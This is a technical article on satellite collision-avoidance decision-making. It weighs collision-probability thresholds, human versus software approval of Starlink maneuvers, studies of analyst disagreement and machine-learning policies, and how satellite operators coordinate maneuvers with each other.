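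Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data that each model assumes. ESA's example uses accurate CDMs and a large satellite, which raises Pc for any given pass. When Merz and colleagues used the less accurate public catalog for another orbit, maneuvers either removed less than half of the risk or were too frequent to be practical. According to Kratos' *The growing gap between orbital data collection and data confidence*, COMSPOC's 7 percent applies to operators that rely on free public data, and its model also covers collisions between satellites of the same constellation. COMSPOC has a commercial interest in showing that current data are inadequate. Neither estimate is specific to Starlink, so by moving to 10⁻⁴, SpaceX could be accepting anywhere from a few percent of the risk to most of it.

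Other operators have good reasons to maneuver less. ESA once had to interrupt a satellite's work for eight hours to make a 15-second burn. Iridium chose thresholds close to 10⁻⁴ based on how many maneuvers it could make without disrupting its service. For an operator whose maneuvers cause little disruption, a higher threshold would be worthwhile only if the analysts' judgment prevented more collisions than ignoring the extra conjunctions caused.

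Better data could reduce the workload without this sacrifice. In COMSPOC's model, data ten times as accurate, used with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, would remove as much risk as the stricter threshold does now. But new sensors also find more objects. In 2019, Merz and colleagues expected a new US radar to enlarge the catalog roughly tenfold, which would mean far more maneuvers at the same threshold.

### What a few minutes of approval is worth

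Seventeen analysts could approve every Starlink maneuver at five minutes each. Each would handle 96 cases in an eight-hour shift and about 12,000 in six months. If one plan in 10,000 had a flaw that a careful reviewer could find, an analyst would come across one about every five months, after approving thousands of plans with nothing wrong.

Laboratory research suggests that people often miss a computer's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simplified flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded to it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments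 contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a computer's advice automation bias.

In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation least well when other tasks compete for their attention.

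People are more likely to miss rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. In the example, only one plan in 10,000 is flawed.

Frequent false alarms cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts, often for good reasons. In *The confidence deficit in space*, Oltrogge says satellite operators also end up ignoring false alarms, but he gives no measurements. He is COMSPOC's chief scientist and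 argues for the kind of data improvement his company works on.

Apart from Oltrogge's remark, all this evidence comes from flight simulators, image searches and hospitals. The error rates do not apply to satellite operations, where analysts work with different displays and may have more time. But the direction of the effect is probably the same, because five-minute approval also combines reliable software, rare errors and a heavy caseload. Automation bias would lead an analyst to approve a bad burn, and alert fatigue could mean that nobody approves a necessary burn in time.

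Human approval is more realistic for a fleet of Iridium's size. The company's software plans the burns, and a person approves or initiates them. Iridium then announces each burn and waits 8.5 hours before a routine burn or 45 minutes before an avoidance maneuver. It can still change or withdraw the plan during the wait. At Starlink's maneuver rate, a 45-minute wait would leave about 36 maneuvers pending at any moment.

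### Reviewing fewer cases more carefully

A team with enough analysts to review every Starlink maneuver for five minutes could instead review one in twelve for an hour. The operator would then have to choose which maneuvers to review.

Under review by exception, software handles ordinary maneuvers and refers unusual ones to people. If it referred one Starlink maneuver in 100, two analysts could spend an hour on each. SpaceX's staff already handle a roughly similar caseload. The company coordinated with other operators hundreds of times during the half-year, or at most a few times a day.

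Exception rules work only if the software can recognize an unusual case. Rules based only on Pc would miss dangerous passes when the covariance is falsely small, so the rules also need to cover data quality. ESA's analysts often look at how old the tracking data are and how frequently new data arrive, and software could use the same information to decide which cases to refer for human review.

Analysts can find problems that the rules miss by checking a random sample of cases after the maneuvers. If they examine n cases and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. One analyst, spending an hour on each, could check 1,000 Starlink maneuvers in six months. Finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.3 percent at that confidence level, which still allows for about 600 flawed maneuvers. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000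 checks and 29 analysts. Sampling is therefore useful for finding recurring faults but likely to miss rare ones, and it comes too late to stop a bad burn. The sample also has to include conjunctions for which the software decided not to move, because those include the cases with a false covariance.

With batch approval, one decision covers many maneuvers. If SpaceX approved maneuvers every eight hours, each batch would contain about 380. Satellites in their working orbits typically make a burn within about five hours of finalizing the plan, so many burns would be due before anyone had seen them. The plans also affect each other, so cancelling one burn may make a later one unsafe.

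Grouping maneuvers by the other object works better. SpaceX lists the ten objects its satellites avoided most often, all of them other operators' satellites. Together they account for 13,541 maneuvers, or 6.5 percent of the total. One of them, a Chinese satellite called Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809, about ten a day. If an analyst spent a whole day checking the data for that satellite, the result would bear on more maneuvers than the analyst could approve in 18 shifts at five minutes each.

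People can also review the policy that generates the maneuvers. Oktenli (2026) observes in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that a single policy based on statistical estimates can produce 207,152 physical actions in six months. A mistake in the policy affects all of them, and an analyst who looks at one case at a time may never notice it. If COMSPOC is right about the usual threshold, for example, an operator could approve every maneuver correctly and still leave most of the collision risk in place.

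Merz and colleagues suspect that many operators use a threshold of 10⁻⁴ without examining it. For its own missions, ESA usually looks for a threshold that removes 90 percent of the risk from cataloged objects. Its analysts run the model several times with different assumptions about the catalog's accuracy, the age of the data and the mission's end date, then choose a threshold that meets the target in all or most runs. This takes far less work than reviewing every maneuver, but the analysts have to repeat it when conditions change, for instance when a new radar enlarges the catalog or an operator moves thousands of satellites to a different altitude.

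## What human judgment adds to a maneuver decision

Software can check whether the probability of collision (Pc) is above a threshold, so an analyst is useful only for what that check misses. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, presented in April 2025, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues report that operators find cases hard when Pc or the covariance jumps from one warning to the next, when Pc stays close to the threshold, or when the data look wrong.

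### When less knowledge lowers the probability

In the base example, a predicted miss of 500 m and a σ of 200 m give a Pc of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. If tracking were ten times worse, σ would be 2,000 m, and the first factor in the formula would fall from 0.00125 to 0.0000125 because the same probability would spread over a hundred times the area. The exponential would rise only from 0.044 to 0.97, so Pc would drop to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The satellite would seem safer only because analysts knew less about the encounter. Engineers call this probability dilution.

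| σ | Pc for a predicted miss of 500 m |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 200 m | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 354 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 m | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,000 m | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Pc peaks when σ equals the miss distance divided by √2, here 354 m, and the peak is above the usual threshold of 10⁻⁴. To detect dilution, analysts calculate K, the σ at the peak divided by the current σ. For a σ of 2,000 m, K is about 0.18. If K is below 1, better tracking could raise Pc, and some analysts then use the peak Pc instead of the calculated one.

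That cautious approach usually overstates the danger. If the covariance is accurate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is the right estimate given the available data. If new tracking cut σ from 2,000 m to 200 m, Pc would exceed 10⁻⁴ in only about 2.5 percent of cases. Moving on poor data also takes a bigger maneuver. To cut Pc to a tenth, the satellite would have to pass 4.3 km from the object if σ is 2,000 m, but only 660 m if σ is 200 m. Getting more tracking first usually makes more sense.

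Dilution is a good reason not to rely on a threshold alone, but it does little to justify keeping a person in the process, since software can calculate K as easily as Pc.

### What else analysts weigh

Analysts look at how old the tracking data are and how many observations the prediction used. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* (Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, 2025) found that predicted miss distances tended to be less reliable when there were few observations. Analysts also compare successive warnings and trust the latest values more if they have barely changed.

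Analysts consider the geometry of the approach. Height is easier to predict than position along the track, so a large separation in height can justify not maneuvering even when the probability of collision (Pc) is high. They also consider whether the other object is debris or an active satellite that might maneuver, in which case someone has to ask its operator. If another warning will arrive before the decision deadline, they can wait for it.

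Some relevant facts never appear in a conjunction data message (CDM). Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite conjunction that seemed to resolve itself a day after the first warning. Solar activity then changed the predictions, and the conjunction reappeared with only one day left to plan a maneuver. An analyst who knew that a solar storm was likely might have kept monitoring it.

### Six analysts and thirty conjunctions

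To find out how analysts use this kind of information, Ravi and colleagues gave the same 30 conjunctions to six analysts from five organizations: DLR, ESA, GMV, the Korea Aerospace Research Institute and the American satellite company HawkEye 360. The researchers adapted the conjunctions from past ESA warnings, enlarging the objects to raise Pc, and sought cases near the thresholds or with unusual trends. The analysts had to decide at least 1.5 days before closest approach and assume that the other object could not maneuver.

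| Analyst | Decisions to move | Main reasons to move | Main reasons to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Pc rising, or unstable near the threshold | Plenty of time left; Pc steadily below the threshold |
| 2 | 9 | Worrying trend in Pc; miss near or below 100 m | Large separation in height; high uncertainty |
| 3 | 14 | High Pc with little separation in height | Stable separation, even above the threshold |
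| 4 | 11 | Better tracking could raise Pc; small, stable separation in height | Stable covariance |
| 5 | 5 | Better tracking could raise Pc; high Pc with small separation | Pc stable below the threshold; dilution makes the maneuver costly |
| 6 | 1 | Pc above 10⁻³; miss below 100 m | All other cases |

All six analysts agreed on only three of the 30 conjunctions. Agreement between pairs ranged from 37 to 87 percent. The highest figure was for Analysts 5 and 6, who rarely chose to maneuver, so most of their agreement could be due to chance. If one person picked five of the 30 conjunctions at random and another picked one, they would agree about 81 percent of the time.

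Analysts 3 and 4 agreed least often. They matched less than the roughly 51 percent expected if each had chosen at random while maneuvering at the same rate, though with only 30 cases the difference could be chance. The percentages imply that Analyst 1, who chose to maneuver in 17 cases, chose not to in the one case where Analyst 6 did. All three unanimous decisions were therefore against maneuvering.

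Some of this disagreement comes from differences in policy. Analyst 6 used a Pc threshold of 10⁻³, while most of the organizations use 10⁻⁴. But the other five analysts still made between 5 and 17 decisions to move, and their reasons conflict. Analyst 4 treated high along-track uncertainty as a reason to move when Pc was near the threshold, while Analyst 2 treated high uncertainty as a reason to stay. Analyst 1 listed two reasons that apply near the threshold: an unstable Pc as a reason to move, and an unreliable trend as a reason to stay.

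Ravi and colleagues tried to merge the six opinions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. They converted each decision into degrees of belief. A decision to move in a case the analyst considered potentially critical counted as 0.6 for moving and 0.4 for undecided. A difficult decision to stay in such a case counted as 0.75 for staying and 0.25 for undecided. To combine two opinions, the method multiplies their beliefs, discards the product that pairs moving with staying, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Combining one opinion of each kind gives 0.55 for staying, 0.27 for moving and 0.18 for undecided. Staying comes out ahead because the decision to stay was assigned a higher belief than the decision to move.

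The analysts' merged decision was to move the spacecraft in two cases and stay in 26, with two undecided. Without Analyst 6, it was to move in six cases and stay in 24. The consensus is an unreliable standard for training software because removing one person changes it this much.

### Copying the analysts

Ravi and colleagues then wrote a separate set of rules to imitate each analyst. The rules for Analyst 2, for example, call for a maneuver whenever the predicted miss distance is below 150 m. Each set matched its analyst on all 30 cases, but only because the researchers had fitted it to those cases.

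They also tested the rules on 1,600 simulated conjunctions. Half were collisions, which they defined as passes within 50 m, and the rest were misses of up to 500 m. The six sets of rules caught between 28 and 51 percent of the collisions. The analysts never judged the simulated cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have done.

The researchers' other model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series of warnings in order. Ravi, Zollo and Fiedler (2023), in *AI for Satellite Collision Avoidance*, had trained earlier models on 200 conjunctions that analysts had labeled. Labeling thousands would have taken too long, so the 2025 network learned from 6,400 simulated conjunctions. In the test it detected 93 percent of the collisions, and 84 percent of its alarms were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.88. When the researchers compared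 it with each analyst on the 30 original cases, F1 was only 0.22 to 0.53.

The network had learned a different task from the analysts. Its training labels came from the true miss distance, and it predicted almost as well without the probability of collision (Pc). The simulation also had no unexpected drag.

The simulated mix was also unrealistic. Half the cases were collisions, compared with only one in 10,000 real conjunctions with a Pc of 10⁻⁴. At the same error rates, the network would raise about 1,800 alarms in 10,000 such conjunctions and would probably catch the one collision. That would be better than maneuvering 10,000 times, but the study doesn't show that the error rates would be the same for real conjunctions.

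### Can anyone predict the final risk?

All six analysts relied on trends in the warnings. If those trends help to predict what happens next, a model trained on thousands of past examples should be able to learn them. ESA's 2019 competition, described in *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020), offers a test of this. The 96 teams received warnings issued at least two days before closest approach and had to predict the Pc in the last warning, which was issued within a day of closest approach.

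The score was the mean squared error in the logarithm of Pc, for cases with a final Pc of at least 10⁻⁶, divided by F2, a measure of how well a forecast separates those cases from the rest. F2 penalizes missed cases more than false alarms. The organizers compared the entries with a baseline that assumes the last known Pc will not change.

| Forecast | Score (lower is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | F2 (higher is better) |
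|---|---|---|---|
| Last known Pc | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Second place | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third place | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Only 12 teams beat the baseline. The winner improved the score by 20 percent, so its typical error in Pc was a factor of about four instead of five, but the winner was slightly worse than the baseline at separating high-risk cases from the rest.

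The winning team first tried automated machine learning, but it did poorly on the test cases, so the team set thresholds by hand. For instance, if the last known Pc was between about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, the team predicted 10⁻⁵. It also used trial and error to find high-risk cases in the test set. When the organizers applied the team's method to 505 new random splits of the data, its F2 was 14 percent lower than the baseline's. A standard machine-learning model trained by the organizers did 1.3 percent better than the baseline. The gain was statistically significant, and Uriot and colleagues consider it the strongest evidence that models can learn something general from these data.

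The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk cases. In those cases the collision probability jumped from very low to very high with no visible trend beforehand, and the measurements were very uncertain.

In theory, trends in the probability of collision (Pc) should be of little use. If the covariance is accurate, later values of Pc will on average equal today's value, even when Pc has been rising. A trend is informative mainly when it shows that the covariance is wrong. Analysts who maneuver a spacecraft because Pc is rising may therefore be reacting to noise, unless they have some reason to doubt the covariance.

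NASA's trials were also disappointing. Mashiku and colleagues review several years of work with about 450,000 past conjunction cases, using methods from clustering to neural networks. A small network that considered many factors did slightly better than ordinary Pc thresholds, but they call the improvement "extremely marginal". Their LSTM's predictions of miss distance were off by 211 m on average, about the same as σ in the base example, and by 2,480 m at most.

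They concluded that none of the methods was reliable enough for operational decisions, and suggested using machine learning to choose which conjunctions an analyst should review. Larger, newer models might extract more from the same records, but dangerous cases are scarce. Only 27 of the 782 conjunctions in the LSTM's data were high-risk.

### Policies that learn when to move

An alternative is to let software learn when to act, without first predicting the risk or copying an analyst. Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choices under uncertainty, in which each choice affects what can happen next. About every eight hours, when a new warning arrives, the software either moves the satellite or waits. It considers the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty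 in the debris's position along its track and the time left. Training aims to minimize

total cost = η · propellant + (1 − η) · final risk

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. For the main comparison, the researchers set η to 0.25.

The simulator was fitted to ESA's competition data, which contained about 161,000 warnings from 11,155 conjunctions. The policy was trained by trial and error and compared with a rule that always waits until 24 hours before closest approach to decide.

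| Test data | Measure | Learned policy | 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Total propellant | 0.7 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Simulated | Propellant per maneuver | 2.2 g | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Total propellant | 0.7 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Historical | Propellant per maneuver | 3.1 g | 4.7 g |

The learned policy uses less propellant per maneuver because it moves earlier, but it moves more often. Dividing the rounded totals by the averages gives roughly 225 maneuvers on the historical data, against about 130 for the 24-hour rule. The policy used more propellant overall on those data, and the cost formula leaves out lost service. In the simulated test, it made more unnecessary maneuvers than the 24-hour rule. An operator that loses hours of observations with every burn would probably prefer to wait.

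The policy still depends on human judgment, because people choose the weight η. The policy's behavior hardly changed for η from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, it maneuvered the spacecraft less often in high-risk cases, and at η = 1 the optimal policy is never to maneuver.

In *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026) trained a neural network to steer a satellite by rewarding it for keeping clear of debris and saving fuel. The network avoided a collision in 97.5 percent of 1,000 simulated episodes in geosynchronous orbit, compared with 20.7 percent for a rule-based controller and 27.5 percent for a simple burn planner.

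These figures are weak evidence about whether software can replace an analyst. The simulator gave the network the positions of up to 100 pieces of debris directly, so it never had to decide whether an uncertain warning justified a burn. The network was also compared with weak controllers. Conventional optimization is much stronger than those controllers, at least for planning ahead. For example, the semi-analytical method of Polli and colleagues reached its target Pc in every test.

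### Is the analysts' judgment better?

Researchers would have to know which decisions were right to show that people make better decisions than software. Ravi and colleagues say that no definitive ground truth exists for the 30 conjunctions in the analysts' study. The ESA competition and Ferrara and colleagues used the final Pc as a substitute, but a model that predicted it perfectly would also reproduce any error in the covariance used to calculate it.

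Collisions are too rare to show what human judgment adds to a maneuver decision. ESA's competition database, which covers 2015 to 2019, has only 30 conjunctions with a final collision probability of 10⁻⁴ or more.

Near misses would be a more practical measure. If the combined radius is 10 m, a pass within 100 m is about 100 times as likely as contact, because the target area is 100 times as large. Researchers could record analysts' decisions on 1,000 conjunctions with a Pc of 10⁻⁴ and expect about ten such passes. They would need tracking accurate enough to reconstruct the true miss distance, which would often be difficult to get for small debris. For satellites that maneuvered, they would also have to calculate where the original path would have led.

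Disagreement between analysts also limits their average accuracy, and this limit can be calculated without knowing the right answers. Analysts 3 and 4 agreed on 11 of the 30 conjunctions. If each conjunction had one right answer, both could have been right on those 11, and exactly one was right on each of the other 19. They therefore made at most 41 correct decisions out of 60, an average of 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

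There is not always a single right answer, because organizations accept different amounts of risk. But an organization can decide in advance how much risk it accepts, and software can then apply that decision consistently. A better defense of the analysts is that Ravi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and analysts would probably agree much more often on ordinary ones. However, difficult cases are the ones an operator would send to people if software handled the rest.

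Copying the analysts is therefore a poor goal for software. A perfect copy would repeat their inconsistencies, and software judged by its agreement with them could never be shown to outperform them. Writing down an analyst's rules can still help an organization see what policy it actually follows. Ravi and colleagues also suggest using such rules to filter out cases that are unlikely to become dangerous.

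The experiment left out much of what people could contribute. The analysts could not order more tracking, call another operator or combine the avoidance burn with a routine one. In a survey before the experiment, participants named coordination with other spacecraft, unexpected changes and hard-to-quantify factors in maneuver planning as obstacles to automation. In the 2010 Envisat case, ESA discovered the danger by requesting new radar tracking, because the catalog data could not have revealed it.

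*Space AI* (2025), a review of artificial intelligence in space, recommends automating well-defined steps and leaving final approval to people when time allows. There is little evidence to support leaving final approval to people. An analyst who has only the same CDMs as the software has no clear advantage over it, and automation bias may lead them to accept its output uncritically. People are more likely to improve the decision before final approval, while they can still get new information.

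None of these researchers has run a direct test, which would give analysts and software the same simulated conjunctions, with realistic drag and known outcomes. The analysts would also be able to request tracking or question the other operator.

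## Coordination between operators whose satellites both maneuver

An operator avoiding a piece of debris can plan around an object that will not maneuver. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may have received the same warning and be planning a maneuver too. Hejduk and colleagues note that operators do not have to register contact details with a screening center. Operators also have no common risk level at which to act, and their computers have no standard format for exchanging decisions. Unless two operators have already agreed who will move, someone has to contact the other operator to decide.

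### How two good plans can cancel out

Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 m above satellite B. They will meet almost head-on, so separation in height matters most. If the combined radius is 10 m and σ is 100 m in each direction, Pc is about 3 × 10⁻³. That is well above the usual threshold of 10⁻⁴, so both operators have good reason to act.

A's operator decides to widen the gap by raising A by 400 m. B's operator also wants to raise its satellite, which needs a boost anyway because drag has lowered its orbit. Raising B by 500 m would take it safely over A's current path.

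| What happens | Gap in height | Pc |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 100 m, A above | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Only A moves | 500 m, A above | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only B moves | 400 m, B above | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both move | 0 m | 5 × 10⁻³ |

Each plan appears safe when its operator checks it against the other satellite's published path, but together the plans put the satellites on a collision course, with a collision probability of 1 in 200. Two plans are unlikely to cancel so exactly. But if both operators chose 400 m, the gap would still be 100 m, and both would believe they had dealt with the danger.

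Even when A's operator is responsible for avoidance, B's operator has to keep B on its announced path until the encounter is over, because a routine burn could put B in A's new path.

Hejduk and colleagues write that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, since Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not maneuver.

### Why faster decisions need faster sharing

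A simple model shows how the risk of planning blind depends on speed. Suppose both operators finalize their plans at random moments within a period W, and each plan takes a time L to reach the other side. If the two moments are less than L apart, neither operator has seen the other's plan. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − L/W)²

or 100 percent if L is longer than W.

| Period in which both operators decide | Plans take 8 hours to arrive | Plans take 5 minutes to arrive |
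|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 31% | 0.3% |
| 12 hours | 89% | 1.4% |
| 5 hours | 100% | 3.3% |

These figures are the chances that one satellite's maneuver is planned without knowledge of the other's, not the chances of a collision. Operators who take two days to decide can reduce the figure in the top row by telephoning each other, but satellites that decide for themselves within a few hours don't have that option. A Starlink satellite that is climbing or descending typically makes its burn within about an hour of finalizing the plan, so there is roughly a seven-in-eight chance that no military screening takes place in between.

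Starlink's planning cycle works when other operators announce their maneuvers well ahead. When two constellations both plan at short notice, Hejduk and colleagues call the conflict "simply not resolvable" with the existing process. Slowing the planning of both constellations would help but would lose the main advantage of automation. If the operators receive each other's plans within minutes, both constellations can continue to plan at short notice.

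### Aeolus and OneWeb

In the Aeolus case of September 2019, the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance was off because SpaceX then used it only on satellites in their working orbits, so ESA had only SpaceX's staff to coordinate with. According to a SpaceX spokesperson quoted by The Space Review, if the paging fault had not hidden the later messages, the on-call operator would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. ESA raised Aeolus's orbit slightly, the first time it had moved that satellite to avoid a collision.

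Aeolus's maneuver was safe partly because the Starlink satellite did not maneuver too. If the Starlink satellite's software had been running, it might have planned its own burn, and ESA would have had no quick way to find out because the messages were going unread. Holger Krag of ESA concluded that exchanging emails would not be viable as traffic grew, and SpaceX's David Goldstein agreed. SpaceNews reported that by April 2021 ESA's director of operations was describing close cooperation with SpaceX.

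That same month, SpaceX was in a public dispute with OneWeb, another satellite internet company. OneWeb-0178, one of 36 satellites launched on March 25, was climbing through the altitude of Starlink-1546. OneWeb said the first military estimates, on March 30, gave a miss distance of about 60 m and a 1.3 percent chance of collision on April 3.

Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, first said that SpaceX had disabled its automatic system so that OneWeb's satellite could maneuver safely. He later told *The Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had said it couldn't do anything to avoid a collision and had therefore switched the system off. He also told the NZ Herald that OneWeb's engineers at first got no reply to their emails and were then told not to worry. He said they were not prepared to leave the response to Starlink's software because "we had no idea how it worked".

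SpaceX (2021) gave a different account in a filing to the FCC:

- **April 1, 18:26 UTC:** OneWeb emailed SpaceX, which replied within minutes that its satellite could maneuver.
- **April 2, 12:20:** OneWeb asked for details. SpaceX explained that its satellites moved when Pc exceeded 10⁻⁵, about 12 hours before closest approach.
- **17:30:** On a call, SpaceX offered to maneuver manually, but both sides agreed to wait for the next warning.
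- **19:15:** SpaceX recommended waiting longer. OneWeb needed more time to prepare a maneuver, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance. SpaceX did so and confirmed it.
- **22:50:** OneWeb sent its maneuver plan.
- **April 3, 11:27:** OneWeb's satellite maneuvered.

The military put the actual miss distance at 1,120 m, and LeoLabs, a commercial tracking company, put it at 1,072 m. SpaceX said there had been no close call. The miss distance alone does not prove this, because OneWeb's satellite had already moved. SpaceX also said that Pc had fallen below the threshold in new warnings issued before the burn, but it is unclear from the filing whether those warnings accounted for the planned burn.

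The companies also disagreed about the estimated risk. According to SpaceX, OneWeb acknowledged that its covariances were too small. With a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 60 m, a σ of 50 m gives a collision probability of about 1 percent, while a σ of 500 m gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Covariances that were too small could therefore account for most of the high estimate. SpaceX said the valid estimates were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

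SpaceX told the FCC that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied making the offer and stood by its statements. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since OneWeb was opposing a change to SpaceX's license and wanted the FCC to stop SpaceX from relying solely on its automated system.

Both companies agree that SpaceX switched off the Starlink satellite's avoidance software and that OneWeb then moved its satellite. OneWeb had to commit to a maneuver before the Starlink satellite would have decided whether to move, so it could not plan around that decision. Turning the software off made the Starlink satellite's path predictable but removed a backup if OneWeb's burn failed. Operators can sometimes coordinate with the software on. In March 2020, after the two companies had discussed another conjunction, a Starlink satellite made the avoidance maneuver autonomously.

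### A newly launched satellite

On December 10, 2025, a Kinetica 1 rocket operated by the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine spacecraft. About two days later, one of them passed roughly 200 m from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, head of Starlink engineering at SpaceX, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of satellites already in orbit (Space.com, *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*). CAS Space answered that it had followed the required launch procedure and that the satellite's operator was responsible by the time of the close approach (heise online, *Dangerously Close*).

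Prelaunch collision checks cover only a limited time after liftoff, and the military cannot routinely screen a new satellite until it has identified and cataloged it. SpaceX told the FCC in July 2026 that the gap between the end of prelaunch coverage and the start of routine screening lasts from a day to several weeks. During that time, neither onboard software nor an analyst can reliably avoid the new satellite unless its operator shares its trajectory.

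In that half-year, Starlink's avoidance system failed in five cases involving newly launched objects. Three involved payloads from this launch, though SpaceX does not say whether the 200 m pass was one of them. The other two involved satellites launched on the American company Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, so the problem is not limited to Chinese launches.

SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 km, below most working spacecraft. It arranges temporary catalog numbers before launch and uploads ephemerides as soon as it can after the satellites separate, usually within hours. Other operators could also arrange numbers and upload ephemerides this early, even when their rocket goes straight to a busy altitude.

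### Agreements between pairs of operators

NASA and SpaceX have agreed in advance that SpaceX is responsible for all avoidance maneuvers between their two fleets. NASA publishes its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them afterwards. This notice period covers the 16 hours operators allow for military screening and leaves some time to send the results to the Starlink satellites.

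Hejduk and colleagues, who include NASA and SpaceX staff, say the agreement works well. But SpaceX makes every maneuver, and NASA gives up the freedom to change its plans at short notice. A second constellation that plans only hours ahead could not accept NASA's role without becoming much slower.

For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The operator of the passing satellite is responsible while closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the handover is 24 hours before closest approach, for example, the other operator can move its satellite and publish the new path before then. If that maneuver fails or only partly removes the risk, the Starlink satellite can still respond.

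Under such an agreement, OneWeb could have moved first in 2021 while Starlink's software stayed on as a backup. If the operator that moved first failed to remove the risk in 1 of 50 cases, and SpaceX failed in 1 of 100, both would fail in 1 of 5,000, provided the failures were independent. They often would not be, because a wrong ephemeris could mislead both operators.

SpaceX says coordination agreements between operators make it hard to count how often other satellites move to avoid Starlink. Excluding maneuvers made under those agreements, it counted fewer than 20 from December 2025 through May 2026. Starlink satellites made more than 200,000 collision avoidance maneuvers in the same period.

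Separate agreements between pairs of operators become unwieldy as the number of operators grows. The 90 organizations in the TraCSS pilot form 4,005 possible pairs. Many of those pairs will never have satellites that pass near each other, but the operator of each new constellation may need agreements with all the operators whose satellites fly nearby.

### The Starling experiment

NASA's four Starling satellites were originally due to reach orbit at 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink constellation, because they shared a rocket with other payloads. Negotiations raised the altitude somewhat, but the two fleets still passed near each other, and both could plan their own maneuvers. In 2021 NASA, SpaceX and their partners began designing a way for such fleets to coordinate automatically.

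A computer on the ground would hold the current planned path of every participating satellite. Whenever an operator submitted a new path, the computer would compare it with all the others and send out any warnings in less than a minute. Operators could submit a path in three ways:

| Submission | Meaning | Who receives the warnings | Does it replace the current path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A path the operator is exploring | Only the sender | No |
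| Candidate-definitive | A path the operator will fly if screening finds no serious conjunction | All operators involved if it passes, only the sender if it fails | Only if it passes |
| Definitive | A path the operator intends to fly whatever the result | All operators involved | Yes |

An operator could also submit a ranked list of candidate-definitive paths, and the computer would accept the highest-ranked one that passed. This suits satellites whose ground contacts are too short for repeated attempts.

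Each serious conjunction would appear on a shared board with one of three labels. "None" means neither operator has taken a position. "Claimed" means one operator has promised to resolve the conjunction and will soon submit a new path. "Refused" means an operator will not move, perhaps because its satellite has no working thruster, there is too little time, or the risk is below its threshold.

In the earlier example, A's operator could test the 400 m raise as a candidate, claim the conjunction, and submit the new path as definitive. B's operator would see the claim and postpone its boost. If B's operator submitted the 500 m raise anyway, screening against A's new path would reveal the collision course within a minute. If A's operator instead refused to maneuver, B's operator would know at once that it had to act.

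The designers first expected to require candidate-definitive submissions from every operator, so that the database would contain only safe paths. But a path that was safe when accepted could become dangerous after a solar storm or a routine update from a satellite that could not move. Whichever operator submitted an update next would have to solve the problem. An operator could avoid this work by updating less often, even though everyone's safety depends on frequent updates.

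Newman and Hejduk considered a central authority that would decide which satellite moves. It would need detailed and possibly proprietary information about every satellite, and rules for every pair of operators. Even the fairly uncontroversial rule that a passing satellite should give way has exceptions that constellations have negotiated among themselves. Newman and Hejduk think it highly unlikely that Europe, Japan, India and Australia would accept a single set of rules, let alone Russia and China. The authority would also have no way to make an operator obey.

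With the board, operators choose who moves, and regulators can check the record afterwards. The board also works better than a standing rule when something fails. A standing rule might assign a maneuver to an operator whose control center is offline, and the other operator might not know about the outage. On the board, the conjunction would stay unclaimed, and the other operator could step in.

The board does not guarantee a fair division of the work. If one operator has to commit 24 hours before closest approach and another can wait until 12 hours before, the second can wait for the first to move. Hejduk and colleagues leave guidance on this to licensing authorities.

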